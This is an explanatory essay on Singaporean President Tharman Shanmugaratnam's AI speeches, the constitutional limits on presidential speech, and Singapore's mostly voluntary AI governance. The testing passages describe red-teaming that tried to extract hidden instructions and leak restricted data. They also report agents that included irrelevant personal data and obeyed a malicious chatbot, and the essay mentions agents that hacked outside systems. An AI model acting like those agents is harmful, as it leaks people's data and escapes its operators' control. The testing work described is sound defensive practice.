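# Tharman Shanmugaratnam's speeches on AI and Singapore's approach to AI governance

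## What may a president of Singapore say about government policy?

Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the ninth President of Singapore, trained as an economist and spent more than two decades in politics with the ruling People's Action Party (PAP), serving as finance minister, deputy prime minister and senior minister. He won the presidential election of 1 September 2023 with 70.4 per cent of the vote, according to *Singaporean presidential election as a litmus test for the nation's ruling establishment* (2023), an analysis by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. Since taking office that month, he has spoken often about the dangers of artificial intelligence, its effect on jobs, and the rules that countries might agree for it.

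The Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, and the Cabinet (together "the Government") make Singapore's AI policy, and a National AI Council coordinates the work. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information is the lead ministry. Its agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), regulates media and telecommunications and publishes guides for companies that use AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs deals with other states. The Singapore government's *White Paper on the Review of Specific Aspects of the Elected Presidency* (2016) makes the Prime Minister and Cabinet, not the President, responsible for national policies. So when Tharman calls for rules on AI, it is not obvious whether he is announcing a decision, defending one, or giving his own opinion.

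Two terms come up throughout his speeches and the Government's documents. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as people, though researchers disagree about the exact threshold.

### The rule and its exceptions

Under Article 21(1) of the Constitution, the President "shall" act on the advice of the Cabinet, or of a minister acting under its authority, when he exercises his functions under the Constitution or any other written law. This advice is binding. Article 24(2) gives the Cabinet the "general direction and control of the Government".

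The exceptions date mostly from 1991, when Singapore moved from a president chosen by Parliament to one chosen by voters and gave the office a set of vetoes. Three accounts from 2011 go through them: a talk by the constitutional scholar Kevin Tan, which Philemon and Tan (2011) reported; the opening remarks of the diplomat and law professor Tommy Koh at a forum on the presidency (Koh (2011), in *Tommy Koh's Prepared Remarks*); and a statement by the Ministry of Law (2011). With one addition from 2023, the President may use his own judgment in:

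- appointing the Prime Minister, and refusing a request to dissolve Parliament;
- refusing assent to bills that would draw on reserves built up by earlier governments, reduce his own powers, or change how the state invests citizens' compulsory savings;
- refusing certain government loans and guarantees;
- refusing the budgets and senior appointments of listed public agencies and government companies;
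- refusing appointments to key offices, such as Chief Justice, Attorney-General and Commissioner of Police;
- deciding whether a person stays in detention without trial when an advisory board recommends release and the Government disagrees;
- letting the anti-corruption bureau pursue an investigation that the Prime Minister has refused to allow;
- settling a disagreement between the Cabinet and an advisory council over orders that restrain religious leaders;
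- agreeing, or declining, to hold an international post in a private capacity.

None of these concerns AI. If the Government wanted to build data centres with past reserves, it would need the President's consent to withdraw the money, but he would have no say over the data centres themselves. IMDA is not one of the listed agencies, so its budget does not go to him for approval either. Eugene Tan, a law professor at Singapore Management University, argued during the 2023 election that the custodial powers are reactive and that the presidency is not a site of political power (commentary summarised in SMU, 2023).

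### The argument over presidential speech

The list settles what a president may veto but is less helpful on what he may say, because Article 21(1) governs the exercise of "functions" and the Constitution does not specify whether giving a speech is one.

That gap led to a public argument in 2011, when several presidential candidates promised to speak up for the people. The hotelier Ho Kwon Ping, then chairman of Singapore Management University, defended their position most carefully. He argued that because voters choose the President directly, the President has a popular mandate to speak on issues as long as the views are not partisan. His model was Ireland, where the president is elected but largely ceremonial. The Irish president needs the government's approval for certain formal addresses but can otherwise speak fairly freely, as long as he or she does not criticise the government. Koh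 thought supporters of this view had a fair point, because a president elected by citizens is in a different position from a British monarch, who inherits the throne, or an Indian president, whom legislators choose.

K. Shanmugam, then minister for law and foreign affairs, rejected all of it at the same forum. Shanmugam (2011), in *Speech by Minister for Foreign Affairs and Law, Mr K Shanmugam*, argued that the President has only the powers the Constitution gives him. He therefore cannot speak independently unless an article allows it, and all his public acts, including speeches, need Cabinet advice unless they fall under one of the vetoes. Shanmugam traced Article 21(1) back through the Malaysian and Indian constitutions to British practice, and gave the example of Edward VIII, whom the British cabinet in 1936 would not allow to broadcast his reasons for wanting to marry Wallis Simpson.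 By the same reasoning, a president could hardly speak about transport fares without Cabinet advice.

Shanmugam replied to the argument from the popular vote that ministers are elected too, and nobody thinks this gives the Cabinet powers beyond those in the Constitution. The vote gives the President's vetoes moral authority but does not add to them. He also objected that if the President publicly called for a policy and the Government adopted it, it would be unclear which of them was responsible for the result. He said a president with opinions should take them to the Prime Minister in private, where an experienced and respected president can have considerable influence. Koh wondered whether this was the middle path, since S. R. Nathan, the President at the time, had said he did that.

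The legal scholars allowed a president somewhat more freedom to speak than the minister did. Kevin Tan agreed that a president should not publicly criticise government policy, but he thought there were infinitely many "grey areas", including whether a president may publicly call on the Government to act. The sharpest textual challenge came from a non-lawyer on the same platform, the blogger Alex Au, who asked which acts count as discharging the President's functions. He asked whether the Prime Minister must script an impromptu speech or approve the President's shirt. Shanmugam's premise answers this only by assuming that everything a president does in public is official.

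Both sides ruled out open criticism of the Government. They did not settle whether a president may make speeches that criticise nobody but that the Cabinet did not ask for, such as reflections on a new technology. According to Soon (2011), in *IPS Forum on the Elected Presidency*, speakers at the forum thought it would be unacceptable for a president to comment on Singapore's position on international conventions, such as one on the rights of people with special needs. By that standard, it would also be unacceptable for a president to give his own view on whether Singapore should sign an AI treaty.

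Practice has been less clear. The Online Citizen (2023), a news site critical of the Government, argued that public comments on the law by Tharman's predecessor, Halimah Yacob, contradicted the strict reading. Her comments would contradict it only if she made them without the Cabinet's agreement.

The 2023 campaign prompted that article. On 24 August the Elections Department and IMDA jointly issued a correction to a broadcast by one of Tharman's rivals, Tan Kin Lian, for misdescribing the President's powers. Ong (2024), in *Singapore's 2023 presidential election*, lists both independence and the limits of the role among the issues of the contest. Tharman had left the PAP to stand. *Tharman Shanmugaratnam as President*, part of the unsigned online anthology Singapore: The Improbable Nation, summarises the complaint that a man who had helped write the Government's policies for two decades could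 not be an independent check on it. His supporters pointed to his record of candour in office. The anthology describes his own pitch as a presidency vigilant over the reserves and intellectually engaged with the world. Neither aim requires a right to contradict ministers. On 2 September, the day after the vote, he said that he would follow the Cabinet's advice on his international posts, according to ConstitutionNet (2023), a site that tracks constitutional change.

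### The 2023 amendment

Because of those posts, the Government soon had to put part of the answer into law. Tharman had kept four of them from his time as senior minister, and the Cabinet at first meant him to hold them in his official capacity as president. Wong (2023) told Parliament in *Opening Speech by DPM Lawrence Wong for the Second Reading Debate* that the organisations wanted members who would give independent views, but a president acting officially could only represent the official Singapore position "in everything he says". The Attorney-General advised that the Constitution did not clearly provide for him to act in any other capacity.

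The remedy was a new Article 22Q, set out in the Parliament of Singapore's *Constitution of the Republic of Singapore (Amendment No. 3) Bill* (2023). It lets the President hold an office in a foreign or international organisation in his private capacity if the Cabinet advises that this is in the national interest, he agrees, and the office does not breach the existing bar on activities such as running a business. The Cabinet may then advise him not to say or do something in that office, and he must comply. He must also resign from the office if the Cabinet advises him to. The Government Gazette must publish a notice whenever he takes up or gives up such an office.

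According to the explanatory note, Article 21(1) does not apply to him in these posts. Under Article 22Q he can therefore say what he likes until the Cabinet objects, whereas on the strict reading a president needs the Cabinet's authorisation first. Wong added that, as a general rule, the Cabinet would advise him against commenting on domestic politics, laws and policies and against making commitments for Singapore. At home, Wong said, he would still have no independent role beyond the listed powers. Tharman may therefore tell an international board that governments should regulate AI more firmly, but not that Singapore's own rules are too weak.

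Parliament passed the Bill on 22 November 2023 by 75 votes to eight. All seven Workers' Party members present and one Progress Singapore Party member voted against it (Mothership, 2023). Gerald Giam of the Workers' Party objected in *Should the President take up external appointments in his private capacity?* (2023) that the Cabinet cannot check what a president says in closed meetings abroad. The Government argued in the debate that a president could "express private views but still serve in the national interest" (Goh, 2023). That does not fully answer Giam's concern, since the Cabinet can only object to remarks it hears about. His concern matters less for Tharman's speeches on AI, most of which have been public.

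Two days later, the Gazette listed the four posts (Kwa, 2023, *President Tharman accepts positions in 4 international organisations*). Tharman chairs the trustees of the Group of Thirty, a body of senior economic policymakers, financiers and academics. He also sits on the World Economic Forum's board of trustees, which Wong described as advisory and not directly involved in running the organisation. The other two posts were as co-chair of a global commission on the economics of water and of the advisory board for the United Nations' *Human Development Report*.

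His World Bank role is not among them. Tham (2026), in *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads*, identifies him as co-chair of the bank's High-Level Advisory Council on Jobs but does not say in what capacity he serves. If he serves in a private capacity, Article 22Q requires a separate Gazette notice.

### Four kinds of speech

Whose view an audience hears from Tharman depends a good deal on the occasion.

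When Tharman opens a session of Parliament, he presents the Government's plans, so his address of 5 September 2025 is not evidence of what he personally thinks about AI. The speech followed that year's general election and set out what ministers meant to do over the next five years, including helping firms adopt AI and retraining workers. *Protecting Singaporeans & Inclusive Growth* (2025), in the PAP's magazine Petir, presented it as a summary of the government's plans. Eugene Tan, in a newspaper column republished by SMU (2025), used "the president" and "the government" interchangeably and noted that the passages on AI built on what Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had said at the National Day Rally three weeks earlier. Ministries followed the address with more detailed plans.

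Speeches at events that the Government hosts in Singapore are harder to interpret. The main example is "Regulating AI: The Art of the Possible, the Attainable", which he gave in May 2024 at the opening gala of the Asia Tech x Singapore summit, a conference that IMDA helps to organise. He was speaking at home and as President, so Article 22Q did not exempt him from the strict rule. One can infer at least that the Government was content for him to give the speech at its event. But ministers can be content with an argument without having adopted it, and such a speech may well mix official policy with the President's own thinking.

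Tharman speaks for Singapore on state visits, such as those to India, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico in 2025. Koh called President Nathan the country's "no. 1 diplomat" but also said that a president has no power to pursue an independent foreign policy. So a line about AI cooperation in a banquet speech is good evidence of Singapore's diplomatic position but weak evidence of Tharman's own views.

Tharman should be speaking most clearly for himself in the lectures and panels that go with his international work, such as the World Economic Forum's meetings in Davos or the October 2026 panel on AI and jobs in Bangkok, where he appeared with the heads of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The legal position of these appearances is less clear than the amendment suggests. Article 22Q protects what he says "in the performance of the functions" of an office, but a trustee who joins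 a panel at Davos may or may not be performing a trustee's functions. A guest lecture, like the one he gave at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Washington in October 2025, belongs to no office. Audiences also don't see him switch between roles. Tham's report from Bangkok describes him as President and co-chair in the same sentence, and its photograph came from Singapore's digital ministry. Wong had made a similar point in 2023, when he said that "private capacity" did not mean the President was acting outside his work duties.

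Neither the constitutional texts nor the reports of these events show whether anyone in the Government cleared Tharman's remarks on AI in advance. On Shanmugam's reading, the Cabinet must have authorised Tharman's official speeches, though that could mean anything from line-by-line approval to a general understanding. When he speaks in a post he holds under Article 22Q, the law does not require the Cabinet to see the speech beforehand.

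## How does Singapore govern AI?

When a company in Singapore starts using AI, the Government first offers it money and advice, then voluntary guides and tests. Enforceable rules come last and mostly apply to particular uses, such as a medical device that runs on AI or a faked video of an election candidate.

### The strategy

Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, launched the second National AI Strategy (NAIS 2.0) in December 2023. It aims to use AI "for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World". The strategy has ten headings, which the Government calls enablers. *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), a factsheet from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), lists the current ones as industry, government, research, talent, capabilities, ecosystem integration, compute (computing power), data, trusted environment, and "leader in thought and action".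 Ecosystem integration, which was called placemaking in 2023, means getting companies, researchers and officials to work together. Governance falls mainly under trusted environment, and its international side falls under "leader in thought and action". The other eight enablers mostly aim to get more AI built and used.

In his February 2026 budget speech, Wong, by then Prime Minister, announced a National AI Council that he would chair and that would cover research, regulation and investment promotion. He also said that Singapore would not compete to build the largest frontier models (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore launches national AI programs, new council to drive sector-wide deployment*). That choice also affects governance, because if foreign companies build the most capable models, Singapore's officials have little influence over how those companies train them and more over the local firms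 that use them.

The council's main projects are the National AI Missions, which cover advanced manufacturing, financial services, healthcare and connectivity (air, sea and land transport). The Singapore government's *NAIS update*, published in May 2026, puts these sectors at around 40 per cent of GDP in 2025. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, gave the figure as "over 40%" on the same day. Teo (2026), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, used the airport as an example of the problems she had in mind. A new terminal will add room for about 50 million passengers a year, but the airport can't handle many more flights without a better air traffic management system. Wong also promised more regulatory sandboxes, where firms can try out AI under controlled conditions, and a review of sector rules that slow the use of AI.

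A separate programme for smaller firms has a target of 10,000 enterprises over three years. IMDA keeps a list of approved digital products that small firms can buy with a grant. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, IMDA will raise the share of AI products on the list from 30 to 50 per cent. Firms can also claim up to S$50,000 a year of AI spending under a tax scheme for the 2027 and 2028 assessment years.

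### The Model AI Governance Framework

IMDA's guides for organisations share one name, the Model AI Governance Framework. There are now three, and the later ones build on the first.

Singapore's original Model AI Governance Framework dates from 2019, with a second edition in 2020. Its two principles are that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should serve human interests. An organisation that follows it assigns responsibility for AI internally, decides how far people should be involved in each kind of decision, manages its data and models, and tells customers how it uses AI. To decide how far people should be involved, the organisation estimates how likely a wrong decision is to hurt someone, and how badly. A person should make the final decision when both are high, but the system can run by itself when both are low, as with product recommendations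 in an online shop.

The 2024 version covers generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. A company that builds an application on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or fix the model, so the guide divides duties along the supply chain. Its nine headings are accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety research, and AI for the public good. Under these, for example, developers should disclose how they trained and tested a model and help people tell whether AI made a piece of content. Some headings, such as safety research, apply as much to governments as to companies.

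In January 2026 IMDA added a guide on AI agents, which are systems that plan a task and carry it out in several steps, such as looking up a customer's record, changing it and sending an email. The Government describes it as the first such guide from any government. The May edition, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. It covers any organisation that deploys agents, whether built in-house or bought, and has four parts.

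The organisation first decides whether a task suits an agent. It considers how much damage a mistake could do, which depends on whether the agent can see personal data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo what it does. It also considers how likely a mistake is, which rises with the agent's freedom, its exposure to outside systems and the complexity of the task. It then gives the agent only the tools and data it needs, assigns it its own identity, traceable to a person or department, and makes sure staff can take it offline. The agent should not have wider permissions than the person it acts for. IMDA prefers hard limits to instructions, because cutting off an agent's access to a tool is more reliable than telling the agent not to use it.

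Dayos, a software company headquartered in Singapore, supplied an example from its own IT desk. It scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. An AI agent now handles password resets and similar requests, which make up 60 per cent of the total, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

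Next, the organisation decides who is responsible for what the agent does. Leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and test, security staff look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. Contracts with suppliers should cover security and data protection. A person should approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as deleting data or making a payment. But people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them, so IMDA wants organisations to check the approvers too. Someone who rarely rejects a request, or answers very quickly, may not be reviewing requests properly.

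Tests before release should cover the agent's final answer and the steps it takes to reach it, including whether it followed procedure, called the right tools in the right order, and handled errors. Since an agent may behave differently on the same input, the organisation should run the tests many times. Release should be gradual. GovTech, the Government's technology agency, first gave coding agents to its own staff, on low-risk systems and without access to outside tool servers. After release, the organisation should keep logs that nobody can delete, set alerts for events such as attempts at unauthorised access, and review any change to the system, because even a small change can have large effects in a system of many agents.

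The last part concerns users. Customers should learn at the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and which human to contact if something goes wrong. Employees who work with agents need training, partly so they can still do the job themselves when an agent fails.

This list is sensible and more specific than most statements of AI ethics. But nearly every item is worded as "should" or "consider", and each organisation decides how much remaining risk it can accept. The case studies, in which companies described their own systems, are fair evidence that a business can follow the advice, but weaker evidence that following it prevents harm.

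### Testing a system

AI Verify, which IMDA released in 2022, lets a company check an AI system against eleven governance principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth together with social and environmental well-being. For each principle, the company answers questions about its processes and cites documents as evidence, such as a record of where the training data came from. For fairness, explainability and robustness, software also tests the model itself. If the model approves loans, the fairness test could compare how often it wrongly turns down men and women. The Government has since extended the framework to generative AI, and an open-source tool called Project Moonshot runs benchmark questions and helps with red teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful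 or unwanted output. AI Verify gives the company a report but sets no pass mark, so the company has to judge whether the results are good enough.

Companies can have independent firms test their AI applications through the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which grew out of a pilot. *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (Teo, 2025) describes the pilot as matching testing firms with demand. According to the Singapore government, independent firms had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors in the sandbox by May 2026.

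One of them belonged to City Developments Limited (CDL), a property company whose internal agents answer employees' questions from business data. CDL mainly worried that an employee might get information meant for someone else. Knovel Engineering, the tester, checked what each of seven user accounts could reach across four areas of the business. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually moved the conversation towards forbidden subjects, so that a user cleared only for property data would end up asking about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. They also fed the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

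If a test like this finds no leaks, it shows that the company's access limits held for the accounts and lines of questioning tested. A cleverer trick might still get past the limits, and they might fail when the company next changes the model. The test also doesn't measure whether the system's answers are accurate or fair.

In a different exercise, Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. In one test, an agent filling in applications for social assistance was supposed to leave out irrelevant personal details. It included them in a significant number of cases, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required. In another test, the testers used a malicious chatbot to instruct the agent to open arbitrary web addresses, and the agent sometimes did. IMDA suggests lists of approved websites as one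 remedy.

All of this depends on competent testers, but companies can't easily tell who is competent. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, announced a scheme to accredit independent testing firms. Singapore is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for testing generative AI. A law requiring testing would need both accreditation and a standard, since a regulator can't easily penalise a company for failing a test that every tester runs differently.

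### The safety institute and the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore AI Safety Institute works on the science behind such tests. It is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which took on the role on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre with a $50 million grant that began in October 2022, according to Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*. The grant predates the institute and also pays for the centre's other work, so it doesn't measure what Singapore spends on AI safety. The institute's initial interests were testing, safe model design, content assurance (which includes telling real content from fake) and governance. Digital Trust Centre's *About us* describes its part in policy as "science-based input". This research role gives the institute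 no power to demand a model from a developer or to stop a release.

In a joint exercise in 2025, Singapore's institute and its foreign counterparts, including Japan's, tested two openly downloadable models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers also varied with both, which matters because most large-scale testing relies on AI grading.

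The Singapore Consensus lists research priorities for AI safety. It came out of a conference on 26 April 2025, which Tharman has praised and which more than 100 experts from 11 countries attended. The planning committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Dawn Song, along with Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin from China. The committee drafted the document, building on the International AI Safety Report, and revised it using participants' comments.

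The document sorts research into three areas. Risk assessment covers how to measure what a model can do and how much harm it could cause. Development covers how to build systems that behave as intended, including how to specify what people want and verify that a model does it. Control covers what happens after deployment, including monitoring a system, intervening when it misbehaves, and keeping the ability to shut it down. Scientists from rival countries and companies could agree on this research agenda partly because it does not commit anyone to a rule. For example, an American and a Chinese laboratory can both want better ways to detect a dangerous capability without agreeing on what to do when they find one.

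A second conference in May 2026 drew more than 100 people from 12 countries, and the scientists updated the list to reflect newer capabilities, including agents. The conference was supported by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit; the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers; and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation. Teo said funding had been offered for the projects on the list.

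### Which duties are law?

Most of Singapore's binding rules on AI are either regulations for particular sectors or general laws that apply whether or not a company uses AI.

| Field | Binding rules | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Registration of AI software that counts as a medical device | AI in Healthcare Guidelines, updated in 2026 |
| Finance | Ordinary financial law and supervision | Guidelines on AI risk management, out for consultation in 2025 |
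| Elections | Ban on realistic fakes of candidates | |
| Online harm | Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act | Transparency guidelines for chatbots |
| Personal data | Personal Data Protection Act | Advice on using personal data in AI systems |
| AI agents | None specific to agents | Model AI Governance Framework |

The election law, which Parliament passed in October 2024, is the clearest case of a duty aimed at AI-made content. It bans publishing digitally made online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something he or she did not say or do. The ban covers only candidates and applies only from the day the authorities call an election until polls close. Officials can order people and platforms to take such material down, and a large social media company that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

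In finance, the line between guidance and law is less sharp. The central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, can't prosecute a bank for departing from its guidelines, but it may consider the departure when it assesses the bank's risk. Banks therefore have a much stronger reason to follow the authority's AI guidance than retailers have to follow IMDA's.

Singapore had no general AI statute in early December 2026, and ministers had apparently announced no bill for one. The closest the government had come was in its May strategy refresh, where its plans included "assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation", meaning legislation that applies across all sectors. CNA's *Introduction of Government Bills* (2026) lists four bills that went before Parliament on 8 September, including the Digital Infrastructure Bill. The strategy describes that bill as a way to raise sustainability standards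 for data centres, so it concerns the facilities more than the AI they house.

### The argument over voluntary rules

Several members of Parliament have pressed the Government on its use of voluntary rules. The usual objection to such rules is that the careless companies that pose the greatest risk won't follow them. Sylvia Lim of the opposition Workers' Party asked how MDDI would ensure human accountability for AI agents that deal with the public when no rule requires companies to disclose them. She also asked what would trigger a move from a voluntary code to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) answered both questions in writing on 6 May.

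Members of the ruling party have raised much the same problem. After Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks and how it would audit models. MDDI replied in February that testing standards and technical solutions "are still developing" (MDDI, 2026). In May, Cai asked who should be liable when a language model causes serious harm even though its maker took reasonable precautions (MDDI, 2026). In July, Alex Yeo asked which thresholds would justify regulation and whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about employment (MDDI, 2026).

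The fullest answer came from Teo (2026), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at SID Digital & Tech Forum*. Speaking to company directors on 31 July, she said the Government did not want excessive rules to stop useful experiments. It would offer principles, guidelines and tools but "stop short of making it mandatory until we are very certain". According to the strategy refresh, the Government will legislate where that is necessary and effective, but has found it useful to test its assumptions with voluntary frameworks first. In a later reply, MDDI said that before acting on a specific risk it would consider factors such as how companies deploy the technology, what kind of harm might follow, and how well existing measures work. These are reasonable considerations, but a company can't tell from them when a duty would become compulsory, which is what Lim and Yeo had asked.

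The tone changed somewhat after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems. In September Teo wrote that AI would "in time" need something like aviation's standards and regulations (AsiaOne, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026). By 6 October the Government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). On 4 November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state in the ministry, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and other countries on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

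Teo's argument for waiting is stronger for safety testing than for disclosure. If the Government made a safety test compulsory before anyone knew how to run it well, companies would spend money on certificates that meant little, and people might trust a system because it had one. IMDA already advises companies to tell customers when they are dealing with an agent and to name a human contact, and companies can do both without any advance in testing. The Government could make these two duties law now and leave the harder technical ones until the standards are ready.

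## What has Tharman argued about AI?

Tharman thinks governments can't make AI harmless and shouldn't try, but that they can prevent the worst outcomes, provided they start before anyone knows how dangerous the technology will be. He set out most of this position in two speeches, a year apart, at the opening gala of the Asia Tech x Singapore summit. In 2026 he spoke more about jobs and US-China relations.

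### The "next best"

In his speech *Regulating AI* on 29 May, Tharman (2024) argued that the aim should be to "get the most good out of AI and avoid the worst", borrowing Bismarck's description of politics as the art of the possible and "the next best". He rejected leaving AI to "the law of the jungle", which would let the largest companies set the norms for medicine, social media, democracy and even war. He also rejected the opposite extreme of holding AI back until it did only good. Nobody can guarantee that, he said, so it would amount to a complete moratorium, and the world would lose the medical discoveries that AI might make.

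This means accepting some harm. Some workers will lose their jobs, and governments should help them find new ones. Some misinformation will get through, so schools should teach children to deal with it. But he also counted job losses and misinformation among the dangers to prevent. He warned that a large group of people with middling skills could lose their work, and that AI could harden hatreds in societies where trust is already low. So "the worst" seems to depend on the amount of harm as well as the kind. That makes the principle hard to apply, because a government would have to decide how much job loss or misinformation is too much, and he gave no threshold.

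His most serious example was unsafe AI "going rogue" in weapons or national surveillance systems. One country's rogue system could provoke other countries to respond, with catastrophic results. Every major power therefore has an interest in preventing rogue systems abroad as well as at home.

Tharman also called governance "an enabler for innovation", because people will stop accepting AI if they can't trust it. To build that trust, he wanted "early wins" in uses that people would readily see as good, such as spotting eye disease in medical images, forecasting droughts and detecting fraud. His argument for governance is most convincing where a buyer can refuse the product. A hospital won't buy a diagnostic tool it distrusts, so the maker gains from a credible safety rule. The argument is less convincing for a company training a frontier model, because its investors may care more about being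 first than about public trust ten years from now.

### The race and the three options

A year later, in his speech *Governing AI* on 27 May 2025, Tharman (2025) said more about why companies wouldn't solve the problem themselves. He began by claiming that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, even that of scientists in the field. He also thought that the "boosters" and "doomsters" were both very likely right, since AI's large benefits and large harms come together.

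Tharman argued that seven or eight companies are racing to build AGI because they expect large gains from getting there first, and that for them "safety is in truth a secondary objective". In his view, even a well-meaning company has reason to put speed first when its rivals do. He thought that rivalry between states distorts AI development in a similar way, and that winning "the biggest trophy" does not automatically give a country better healthcare or schools.

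Tharman called it "plainly irresponsible" to leave AI to competition and deal with the damage later. He compared this to passing the tipping points in climate change and waiting to see whether the scientists were right. He said technology leaders should not set the terms of the future, just as "we do not leave it to ..." to decide climate strategy.

The comparison with climate change is fair in two respects. The companies that know the product best also profit from it, and the damage may be irreversible by the time anyone has measured it. But Tharman wants the world to use much more AI, whereas climate policy aims to reduce the use of fossil fuels. The comparison also raises a problem for his proposal, because climate change is the standard example of countries leaving others to bear the cost of restraint.

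Another response is to slow AI down in general. The world might reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in thirty years rather than twenty, and use the extra decade to agree on standards. Tharman said this was "not as crazy an idea as it might seem", since people would still become far healthier and more productive than today. In 2024 he had objected to a moratorium because of the good it would prevent. A slowdown would prevent less good than a moratorium, but he was now willing to say that a ten-year delay would be no huge setback.

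Tharman rejected a slowdown in AI as unrealistic. He argued that rules have to fit each sector and region, so regulating AI across the board would take an extraordinary amount of international agreement. He also argued that some would always "free-ride", using other people's restraint to get ahead.

Tharman argued for encouraging and regulating AI in the sectors where it can do the most good, and for building "coalitions of the willing" that agree on rules before a universal treaty exists. He called healthcare a "prime candidate". He mentioned Singapore's guidelines, under which developers should get feedback from clinicians and patients, and the European Union's decision to legislate. He also favoured using AI against climate change, though he called today's data centres "guzzlers" of energy and fresh water.

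The coalitions would bring together governments, scientists, civil society, and companies that make AI or use a lot of it. In each sector, they would work out norms, decide how much companies should disclose, and agree on benchmarks for comparing the safety of different companies' systems. Tharman also wanted them to work on two dangers that cut across sectors. One was the loss of trust in democracy, for which he said there was no solution yet. The other was unintended escalation in war, where he wanted humans to keep making the decisions.

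### Would sectoral rules reach the developers?

Sectoral rules mostly apply to the people who use AI, while the race Tharman described is among the companies that build it. A health regulator can keep an unsafe diagnostic tool out of hospitals, but it cannot control how fast a developer trains its next model or whether the developer tests that model before its own staff start using it. If developers do put speed ahead of safety, the regulator will encounter the results only when someone turns the model into a medical product.

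His point about the difficulty of regulating across the board is also weaker than it seems. A rule written for hospitals may be useless to a bank, but a rule on how companies train frontier models wouldn't need a separate version for each sector. It would apply to seven or eight companies, by Tharman's count. In his speech, he considered slowing AI in general but not slowing only the most capable models. Free riders could still defeat that narrower option, so his case against it has to rest almost entirely on them.

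Tharman said the leading companies "need rules and transparency so that they all play the game", and that governments have to take part. The common safety benchmarks would presumably cover developers too. In *AI, the Challenge of Mass Prosperity, and Global Disorder*, an interview at Davos on 21 January, Tharman (2026) told Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, that Europe has leverage over them because it is a major market for AI. A developer that wants European customers has to take European rules seriously, wherever it is based. That could make companies test models more carefully before selling them, but it would do much less about models that a company keeps for its own research or supplies only to its country's armed forces.

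### Free riders

If twenty countries required six months of safety testing before a company releases a new model, a developer in a twenty-first country could skip the tests and gain six months. A coalition of the willing leaves out the countries and companies most likely to do this. If free riders are reason enough to give up on a slowdown, it is unclear why they wouldn't defeat the coalition as well.

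At Davos, Tharman argued that there are several AI races rather than one: in foundational research, in applying AI in fields such as healthcare and robotics, and in getting other countries to adopt one's standards and systems. Neither the United States nor China is likely to win them all. A country that gives up some speed in one race can therefore still do well in the others, and the United States and China might both gain from sharing results in areas such as drug discovery. Tharman also made a more modest proposal, that rivals need only "rule out the worst while you compete over the best".

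Countries are much more likely to keep a limited agreement. They are tempted to free ride when they can gain by doing what others have given up, but no country gains if AI starts a nuclear war. The United States and China therefore have little reason to break a promise to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Tharman thought countries had the same common interest in preventing runaway misinformation and cyber warfare by non-state actors. That is less certain, because a government may welcome misinformation in a rival's election or tolerate hackers who attack only its enemies.

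The claim about several races depends on how separate they are. If the first company to build AGI could use it to design better drugs, robots and chips, it would soon lead the other races too. The companies seem to believe something like this, since Tharman himself attributed their haste to the gains they expect from being first. His reply does not solve the free-rider problem, at least in the AGI race.

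Tharman accepted that controlling AI would be very different from controlling nuclear arms during the Cold War. Private companies develop AI, it advances faster than states can understand, and algorithms are much harder to count than warheads. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact can work without trust if it sets shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side needs enough confidence that the other also faces limits. Tharman's common benchmarks could supply some of the warning signs, but he didn't propose any brakes in his two gala speeches or the Davos interview.

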